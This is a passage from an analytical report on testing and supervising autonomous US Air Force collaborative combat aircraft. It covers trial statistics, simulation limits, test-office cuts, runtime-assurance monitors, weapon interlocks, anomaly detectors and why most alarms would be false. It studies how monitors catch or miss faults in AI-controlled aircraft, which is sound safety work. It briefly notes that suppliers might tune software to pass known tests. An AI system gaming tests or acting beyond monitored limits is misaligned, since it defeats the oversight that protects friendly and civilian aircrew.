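Suppose the Air Force wants to show that a CCA would wrongly attack no more than one in 10,000 of the aircraft it should leave alone. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all pass is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Testers can then look for the highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of a perfect record:

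(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n when p is small

If a CCA completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A bound of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials. If the CCA fails once, the testers need about 47,000 trials in total for the same bound. In practice, engineers would fix the fault, and the testers would have to restart the count with the new software.

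One in 10,000 test encounters is not a demanding standard. In 2003, Patriot missiles shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 coalition flights, though a flight is not quite equivalent to a test encounter.

Live testing cannot produce such numbers. If the X-62A's 27 intercepts had all been perfect trials of an unchanged agent, the agent's failure rate could still be about one in nine. At the same pace, 30,000 intercepts would take almost 8,900 flights, or 24 years at one flight a day.

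Only encounters with friendly, neutral or civilian aircraft count towards this bound, because a CCA cannot make a wrongful attack if every aircraft in the test is an enemy. The encounters must also be independent. Hobbs and colleagues note that a trained neural network usually gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. If testers ran an identical simulated encounter 1,000 times, they would learn no more than from running it once. They would learn more from minor variations on 30 encounters, but still far less than from 30,000 different encounters.

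Requiring a pilot to approve each weapon release could reduce the number of trials needed, because a wrongful attack would then require both a mistaken request from the software and a pilot who approves it. If pilots refused nine out of ten mistaken requests, the software could make one in 1,000 and the rate of wrongful attacks would be one in 10,000. Testers would then need only 3,000 trials without a mistaken request to show that the software's error rate is probably no higher than one in 1,000. But they would have to measure refusals using mistakes the software really makes. If they invented obvious mistakes, such as a "hostile" label on a slow airliner, pilots would look better at catching errors than they are.

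### Why simulation cannot settle the matter

A computer can run 30,000 encounters quickly, including some that nobody could stage in the air. The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment let testers fly against many threats at once, which they could not do on an open-air range, according to DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*. In its 2025 report, the office called live testing of every combat scenario "simply not feasible".

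Completing 30,000 simulated trials without a failure can only bound the failure rate inside the simulator. Suppose 1% of real encounters involve something the simulator lacks, such as a new kind of jamming, and the software fails in half of them. The real failure rate would then be at least one in 200, which is 50 times the simulated bound of one in 10,000. Another million trials in the same simulator would not reveal these failures.

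Live flights show where the simulator is wrong. When an agent performs worse in the air than in simulation, engineers can look for the missing detail, add it and train the agent again. This works well for sensor noise and aircraft handling, which they can measure. An enemy's newest jammer is harder to simulate, because testers may have only an intelligence estimate of what it does.

Simulators therefore need constant checking against reality, which costs money. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one broader test strategy because both had too few resources to validate the simulations.

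Testers can also search for failures in a simulator, using software that varies the positions, speeds and radio faults in an encounter until the CCA does something wrong. This may uncover a rare fault in far fewer runs than random sampling, which makes it the better way to improve the aircraft. Because the search deliberately picks unusual cases, it does not give a failure rate, so the Air Force also needs random trials.

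### Each update reopens the question

The bound applies to the tested version of the software. If a supplier retrains the identification model, the 30,000 earlier trials show only how the old model behaved, and even a more accurate update can introduce new mistakes.

Flight tests have shown that swapping suppliers is possible (Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026)). Doing so raises the same problem, because test results for one product don't carry over to another.

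If an update changes only how a CCA searches an area, much of the earlier evidence about its identification software remains useful. The evidence loses some value because a new search pattern may bring the aircraft towards its targets from angles that the earlier trials seldom included. Before each release, testers could rerun a large library of simulated encounters, adding every past mistake to it. They should also keep some encounters secret from the suppliers, who might otherwise tune the software to pass them.

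### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Program managers have reason to want a test to go well, so Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to judge weapons independently. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He called some of its work redundant and argued that it slowed weapons delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

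The order reduced the office's civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (August 2026). The number had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The group that covers air warfare fell from 14 posts to four, then rose to six. Staff told the auditors that they had to take on more programs, some outside their expertise, and for about two months they had no access to a central store of test data.

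The number of programs that the office oversees also fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though part of the drop came from merging entries on its list. The auditors reported worries that the services might use faster purchasing routes to avoid operational testing, which is a more serious concern for new kinds of aircraft. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on one such route.

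Congress has resisted the cuts, but the Arms Control Association reported that the administration still wants to reduce the office's funding by two-thirds. The fiscal 2026 defence act requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its work, and a House-Senate spending agreement offered $336 million for Pentagon testing, about $18 million more than the White House had asked for, according to ArcaMax.

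The public can also see less of what the testers find. By the end of July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. The Pentagon defends the cuts as a way to save money (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

A smaller office could still do good work on CCAs if it concentrated on them. The Air Force also has its own testers, but they work for the service that wants the aircraft. If the Air Force ever sought senior review for a CCA that selects its own targets, the reviewers would need someone independent to judge whether 30,000 simulated encounters resembled real combat.

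### The case for fielding early

Long testing has drawbacks too. Major US weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Another GAO report describes an Army program that made almost 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that did not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage. The Army might have discovered the problem much more cheaply if soldiers had used a few headsets early on.

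The Air Force wants to avoid this with CCAs. Colonel Helfrich said it would first deliver a "minimum viable product", a basic version that works, and improve it with operators' feedback. Members of the Experimental Operations Unit already work beside the suppliers instead of waiting for formal tests to finish. The unit's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jensen, hopes to learn how to use the aircraft in two to three years rather than the usual 10 to 15.

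GAO's auditors also favour minimum viable products but warn against starting with immature technology. Of 40 programs that entered a fast purchasing route between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technologies when they entered.

Early fielding is a good way to find problems that appear often and do little harm, such as a confusing display or a clumsy search pattern. It is a bad way to find out that a CCA sometimes attacks friendly aircraft, because the first such attack could kill someone and might happen only in a war, when grounding the fleet would do the most harm.

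The Air Force could get much of the benefit without that risk by fielding CCAs with their weapons disabled at first. The software would label each aircraft the CCA met and record whether it would have requested a shot, and testers would later compare these records with the aircraft's true identities. If 100 CCAs each met 30 friendly or civilian aircraft a week, they would collect 30,000 encounters in ten weeks. Many would be easy cases, such as airliners on published routes with working transponders, and none would involve a real enemy's deception. The identification software would also need to stay the same for those ten weeks. If suppliers replaced it every week, each version would have only 3,000 encounters, enough to support a bound of one in 1,000.

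## Could misbehaviour in flight be noticed and stopped in time?

Testing will leave some faults in a CCA, whatever their cause, so people and software may have to catch the rest in flight. They must detect the fault, understand it and send a command, and the command must take effect, all before the fault does any damage:

time to detect + time to understand + time to command + time to take effect < time to harm

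A fast response at one step cannot make up for failure at another. For example, a pilot may be able to stop a CCA within a second but fail to notice that it needs stopping.

### Three faults against the clock

Suppose a CCA is flying 1,000 metres from a friendly fighter when a navigation error makes it drift closer at 25 metres per second. The two aircraft will collide in 40 seconds unless somebody intervenes.

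In another case, the CCA labels a friendly fighter "hostile" and requests consent to attack it. As in the engagement that began 60 kilometres apart, the pilot has 40 seconds to answer before the CCA loses its chance to fire.

Suppose the CCA fires without valid consent at an aircraft 20 kilometres away. If the missile averages 1,000 metres per second and the target approaches at 300, the missile arrives in about 15 seconds.

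The times in this table are assumptions, not measurements:

| | Drift towards a friendly fighter | Request to attack a misidentified aircraft | Launch without valid consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 10 seconds | Unknown, possibly never | 3 seconds |
| Understand | 5 seconds | 15 seconds, using another aircraft's sensors | 5 seconds |
| Command | 3 seconds | None: the pilot withholds consent | 2 seconds |
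| Take effect | 4 seconds | None | 2 seconds |
| Total | 22 seconds | 15 seconds plus the time to detect | 12 seconds |
| Time available | 40 seconds | 40 seconds | 15 seconds |

The pilot can stop the drift with 18 seconds to spare. If the CCA closed at 100 metres per second instead, the pilot would have only 10 seconds and would be too late. Onboard software that measured the distance and turned the aircraft itself might need 5 seconds, so it could prevent even the faster collision.

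The mistaken request is the easiest fault to stop, because the pilot only has to refuse, but it is also the hardest to notice. The CCA is flying where it should, its message has the right format, and the "hostile" symbol looks the same as a correct one. The only error is the identity of an aircraft that the pilot may never have seen. A suspicious pilot would have time to check, but nothing in the CCA's behaviour gives a reason for suspicion, so the first sign of the mistake could be an urgent radio call from a friendly pilot.

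An unapproved launch is easy to notice but may be impossible to stop. At a range of 10 kilometres, the missile would reach its target in less than 8 seconds, before the pilot's order could take effect. The pilot may also need more than five seconds to understand the situation, since the carrier group's watch officer did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the Gettysburg fired at friendly jets.

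The 3 spare seconds help only if a pilot can abort the missile. Test ranges commonly fit missiles with a device that destroys them on command, but it is unclear whether an operational AIM-120 would respond to such a command. Two other methods rely on the same CCA that has just fired without permission. It could stop sending corrections, but the missile would continue on inertial guidance and might still find the target with its own radar. Sending corrections that steered the missile towards empty sky might work better, provided they arrived before that radar took over.

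After an unapproved launch, the pilot could still order the CCA not to fire its remaining missiles and could warn a friendly target by radio. The crew of a targeted fighter might have a few seconds to turn or eject, but an airliner's passengers would have no such chance, so protection against an unapproved launch has to work before the missile leaves the CCA.

### How runtime assurance works

Engineers can build some of that protection into the aircraft with runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor supervises complex software during flight. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as a safety filter that engineers design separately from the main controller. It works in four steps:

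1. The complex controller, such as a trained AI agent, proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts whether the aircraft could still get back to safety after that action.
3. If it could, a switch lets the action through. If not, the switch blocks it.
4. A simple backup controller flies a manoeuvre that engineers have already checked, then usually returns control.

The engineers have to show that the monitor will intervene early enough and that the backup will work, but they do not have to understand every decision the complex controller might make.

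Take a CCA flying straight towards the edge of its permitted area. The backup is a level turn, whose radius depends on the aircraft's speed and bank angle:

turn radius = speed² ÷ (gravity × tangent of the bank angle)

A CCA flying at 300 metres per second in a 4 g turn has a turning radius of about 2.4 kilometres. The monitor doesn't need to determine why the CCA is heading for the boundary, but it has to start the turn at least that far away, which is 8 seconds of flight, and somewhat earlier to give the aircraft time to bank.

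An abrupt switch can ruin a manoeuvre that was still mostly safe. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that gradually blends the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × original command + λ × backup command

When the aircraft is far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the original controller has almost complete control. λ rises as the predicted safety margin shrinks, and reaches 1 when no margin remains. At a λ of 0.5, both controllers contribute equally.

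In September 2024, the team tested this system on the X-62A. A human pilot tried to exceed limits on altitude, position and g-force, the load that a manoeuvre puts on the aircraft and crew. Over five flights, the system passed all 14 tests, although the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g.

Fourteen successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of almost one in five. The mathematical guarantee adds confidence only as far as its model of the aircraft is accurate, and that model treated the jet as a single point and ignored wind. The tests also involved supervising a person, so they are indirect evidence about supervising an AI agent, which could approach a limit in unusual ways.

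Hobbs and colleagues describe another kind of backup, which replaces the autonomous controller with a simpler one that can finish the mission. If a CCA's learned tactics became erratic, scripted software could take over and fly a patrol route. The aircraft should not fire during the switch, because consent a pilot gave to one controller should not pass automatically to another.

A monitor's usefulness depends on which commands it can change. One that can alter only the route has to intervene earlier than one that can adjust the flight controls. This could matter for collaborative combat aircraft because different companies write the mission autonomy and the flight software. A mission software supplier without access to the flight controls might have to build a more cautious monitor.

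The backup also depends on the software that carries it out. A YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026 because its autopilot miscalculated for the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). General Atomics' president told Aviation Week that the fault was in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). A monitor that detected the danger and triggered a backup manoeuvre through the same autopilot might not have saved the aircraft.

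### The system that keeps fighters from hitting the ground

Runtime assurance has its best record in preventing crashes into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares an aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at the last moment.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights during development without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) gives a more recent count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground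 and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those crashes.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that one of the pilots saved by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. The pilot could not have understood or responded to a warning, but Auto GCAS could act in time because it needed no human decision.

The Marine Corps wanted similar protection for its older F/A-18s. Its system first warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't respond, it levels the wings and pulls the aircraft up rapidly, then returns control at a safe altitude. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) reports that testers ran 177 test points and found only minor anomalies. They used 16 flights to check for false warnings and recoveries. The Navy also plans to install Auto GCAS on its newer F/A-18s,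 according to Aviation Week.

Auto GCAS has an unusually easy task because the ground is stationary, mapped and incapable of deception, and pilots almost never want to hit it. AFRL notes that the system relies on GPS, which an enemy can jam, so even this task would be harder in war.

Auto GCAS also reverses the division of work planned for CCAs. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the human pilot as the complex controller in Auto GCAS, and simple software as the monitor. When a CCA requests consent, complex software proposes the action and a person acts as the monitor. The aircraft saved so far are therefore evidence that software can supervise people on a narrow, measurable question, but not that a busy pilot can supervise software on a harder one.

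### What a simple monitor can check

Separation between aircraft is almost as easy to measure as height above the ground. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) expresses it as the distance between two aircraft minus a minimum safe distance. If the result is below zero, the aircraft are too close.

A minimum separation distance is hard to set for CCAs because they sometimes fly close together on purpose. A 500-metre minimum would interrupt an ordinary formation, while a 50-metre minimum would leave little time to respond to a fast approach. A rule that combines distance with closing speed works better, since a CCA holding position 200 metres away is safer than one 1,000 metres away and closing at 100 metres per second. The monitor also needs the other aircraft's position, either from its own sensors or from a data link that may fail.

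For weapons, the equivalent of a collision monitor is an interlock, which blocks a launch unless every condition is met. It could require:

- a genuine approval from someone with engagement authority;
- an approval that has not expired or been cancelled;
- a target whose position, speed and heading match the track the person approved;
- a weapons control status that permits the shot;
- a CCA and a target inside the permitted area.

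Software can check all of these in a fraction of a second. If a check fails, the missile stays on the aircraft, which is a simpler backup than a turn or a pull-up. The missile should also stay there if the interlock itself breaks. This would block some legitimate shots, but it is the best protection against a launch without consent.

An interlock cannot detect a mistaken approval. If the CCA labels a friendly fighter "hostile" and the pilot approves the attack, every condition on the list can still be met.

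Whether an aircraft is hostile depends on who is flying it, what that person intends and what the rules of engagement permit. Unlike position, speed and heading, these are not physical quantities that a simple formula could measure. A monitor able to weigh all that evidence would be about as complex as the identification software it was checking. If it used the same radar data and training examples, it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

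Electronic interrogation provides a partial check, and the equipment is improving. D'Urso (2026), in *BAE Systems’ New IFF System Moves Toward F-16 Integration*, reports that a new interrogator has completed the certification required before integration with the F-16. A better interrogator may receive more genuine replies from friendly aircraft, but silence could still mean a broken transponder, as it did with the Tornado.

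Engineers could design the CCA to hold fire if an aircraft gave a valid friendly reply, matched a friendly position on the data link or transmitted a civilian code, whatever the identification software concluded. The airliner that the Vincennes shot down was transmitting the correct civilian code, so this rule could have prevented the missile launch.

An enemy could exploit the veto by imitating a civilian aircraft, and commanders might then want to override it. They could allow only a senior officer with other evidence to do so. The veto would also miss friendly aircraft that sent no reply and were absent from the data link. It would reduce mistaken attacks, but the remaining targets would not necessarily be hostile.

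### Comparing aircraft with one another

CCAs flying together can check one another, since they fly in similar conditions and may detect the same objects. *Real-time Framework for Trust Monitoring in a Network of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2020) proposes scoring each drone's behaviour and comparing the score with those of its neighbours. A drone that used much more energy than the others, skipped tasks or left its predicted path would stand out.

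In a simulated example from *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Hypothesis Testing With Time-Varying Network Topology* (2020), five drones used their observations of one another to identify a compromised member of the team. This kind of check could help if an intruder altered one CCA's software. It would be much weaker if the same bad update reached every aircraft, because they would all behave alike.

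Comparing sensor data is more promising for target identification. Suppose one CCA labels an aircraft "hostile" from a radar return, while another's camera image resembles a friendly fighter. The software could alert the pilot to the disagreement before asking for consent. But readings taken from different distances and angles will often disagree for ordinary reasons.

A CCA could also report its planned actions, such as holding over a patrol point for ten minutes, so that a monitor on another aircraft could raise an alarm if it left early. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a system in which a neighbouring drone or a remote computer checks an aircraft's behaviour against a set of rules.

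This method should detect the drifting CCA well, since nobody planned for it to approach the fighter. It could also reveal a CCA moving into a firing position without an order. It would not detect the mistaken request, because the CCA would attack the track it had declared as its target.

Designers have to decide how closely the aircraft must follow its declared plan. A strict monitor would raise an alarm whenever a CCA left the plan for a better route, but a loose one might miss the start of a dangerous manoeuvre. The plan could therefore set firm limits, such as "do not approach within 30 kilometres of that aircraft", and let the CCA choose its route within them.

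### What published anomaly detectors have achieved

Anomaly detection looks for departures from normal behaviour without requiring the aircraft to declare a plan. In *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019) tested a detector that compared the movements the autopilot commanded with those the aircraft made. They used an uncrewed aeroplane with a two-metre wingspan, and shut off its engine or jammed control surfaces such as the rudder during autonomous flight.

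In *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025), Tan, Minn and colleagues combined 44 rules about normal flight with five machine-learning models that vote on whether something looks wrong, and tested the combination on six types of fault in a drone simulator. The detector in *TGTV* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of real flights in four-second segments. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) describes attempts to detect damaged propeller blades.

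| Test | Faults detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Keipour and colleagues, 22 real flights | 15 of 17 failures | 2 in 29 minutes of flight |
| Tan and colleagues, simulation | 93.84% of anomalies | 2.33% |
| Wang and colleagues, recordings of real flights | 90.2% of faulty pieces | About 6% of flagged pieces were healthy, by calculation from the published scores |
| *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection*, set to detect 80% | 80% | 20.4% |
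| The same detector, set to detect 95% | 95% | 69.4% |

Keipour and colleagues measured an average detection delay of 2.02 seconds and a maximum of 5.6. Either would leave enough time to correct the slower drift in the worked example. But at a closing speed of 100 metres per second, a 5.6-second delay followed by a 4-second turn would leave less than half a second to spare. Their method also assumes that failures are sudden and may miss gradual ones, and navigation errors often develop gradually.

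The detector raised two false alarms in only 29 minutes of flight, or about four an hour. At that rate, a pilot with four CCAs would get one every three or four minutes, although a detector built for a fighter-sized aircraft could do better.

In the blade-damage results, raising detection from 80% to 95% more than tripled the false-alarm rate. The designers considered a 20.4% false-alarm rate acceptable for monitoring in which missing a fault is worse than a false alarm, but it would be hard to accept in a cockpit where each alarm takes attention away from an enemy.

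All four tests involved physical faults, such as engine failures, bad sensors or damaged blades. A CCA with no physical faults can still identify the wrong target, and none of the tests measured how often a monitor would catch that mistake.

A monitor can instead examine the decision-making software itself. Hobbs and colleagues used one that reads activity inside a neural network and predicts how well the network will perform. On data from a satellite, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the satellite stopped pointing where its operators wanted, at about 1,250 seconds. However, the satellite was turning to keep its sensor away from the slowly moving Sun, so the problem took much longer to develop than a missile engagement lasts.

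The same monitor estimates whether the situation resembles the data engineers used to build it. On a CCA, that could give early warning of unfamiliar jamming. It would be less useful against a well-made deception, because an enemy who makes a friendly aircraft look hostile may produce sensor data that look familiar.

Better training data will help, but they will not cover every case. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which presents a large collection of real drone flights, notes that reproducing an anomaly in flight can itself cause an accident. For a CCA, the most valuable examples would include mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, which nobody can stage using live weapons against a crewed aircraft.

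### What the pilot can see

A pilot can notice odd behaviour that nobody wrote a rule for, as Major Search did when the YFQ-42A's agent made an inappropriate turn. But he was supervising one CCA on a simple task.

A pilot 50 kilometres from a CCA would mostly see symbols on a display. The CCA's own reports may determine where its symbol appears, so a navigation error could take the aircraft off course while its symbol stayed on the planned route. The fighter's radar or another CCA could provide an independent position, but the pilot would need a reason to compare the two. The display could compare them automatically and warn the pilot when they differed by more than a set distance.

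Pilots also have information that software may lack. A pilot may remember from the briefing that a damaged friendly aircraft is returning along an unusual route. To use that knowledge, the pilot has to look at the proposed target's position and course as well as its label.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one request for consent in 10,000 is faulty. A monitor catches 99% of faulty requests and raises a false alarm for 1% of good ones. Among a million requests, 100 are faulty and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good requests:

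share of alarms that are real = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

The monitor is right about 99% of requests of either kind, but only about one alarm in a hundred is real. With the detection and false-alarm rates that Tan and colleagues measured for physical faults, only about one in 250 would be real.

A pilot who received 20 requests per mission would see a false alarm about once every five missions and a real one about once every 500. Most pilots might never see a real one. They could reasonably learn that alarms are usually false, and then approve a request they should have refused when the alarm is real.

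For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to raise a false alarm for only about one good request in 10,000. Adding more monitors could increase the number of false alarms. If each of ten independent monitors flagged 1% of good requests and any one of them could raise an alarm, nearly 10% of good requests would trigger one.

The monitor can still be useful despite these figures. If the CCA withdrew every request that triggered an alarm, it would lose 1% of its good shots and prevent 99% of faulty requests from reaching the pilot. That is an excellent trade when the target is distant and threatens nobody. False alarms do the most harm when the pilot has to investigate each one, because a hundred investigations at 15 seconds each would take 25 minutes to find one fault.

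An automatic refusal to fire would do more harm when an enemy was about to fire at a crewed aircraft. False alarms would also probably be more common under jamming or in crowded airspace, so a CCA might lose far more than 1% of its shots in the hardest fights. For urgent threats, the display could show the pilot what triggered the alarm, such as "another aircraft identifies this target as friendly", which the pilot can judge faster than a general warning that something is unusual.

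An alarm is also more likely to be real where faults are common. If jamming made one request in 100 faulty and the monitor's accuracy stayed the same, half the alarms would be real.

Burchett, the Marine officer who commanded one of the F/A-18 test squadrons, told NAVAIR that his team had to be certain the ground-collision system would not "take action when it shouldn't". Testers would need thousands of encounters, rather than 16 flights, to measure the false-alarm rate of a target-identification monitor.

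### What recordings reveal after the mission

After landing, investigators can spend days on questions that a pilot had only seconds to answer in flight. They can compare a "hostile" label with the target's true identity, replay the sensor data and check which aircraft made the mistake first. They can also find out whether a consent message arrived after the message cancelling it, or whether a software version handled consent messages differently from the previous one.

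General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that a safety review isolated the autopilot fault behind the YFQ-42A crash and that engineers corrected the software. Because the review took place after the crash, it could protect only later flights.

A useful recording would include the original sensor data as well as the software's label, because the label alone cannot show why the software was wrong. It should also preserve what the pilot's display showed, when each message arrived, whether the pilot answered and which alarms appeared.

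Recordings from many flights can reveal a fault that would look like chance on a single flight. Suppose an update raises the rate of mistaken requests from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A fleet that makes 1,000 requests a week would go from about one mistake every ten weeks to about one a week. Analysts might recognise the change within about a month, but only if someone had checked what the targets really were.

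The Air Force expects to lose some CCAs in combat, and their recordings may be lost with them. The surviving data would then come mostly from easier missions and make the software look more reliable than it was. Each CCA could send short summaries to other aircraft, and the controlling pilot's fighter could record its side of every exchange, although jamming would leave gaps in both.

Recordings can also preserve the mistaken requests that pilots refuse. Other pilots could then learn about these requests from the incident repository in the Senate committee's draft before they receive the same ones.
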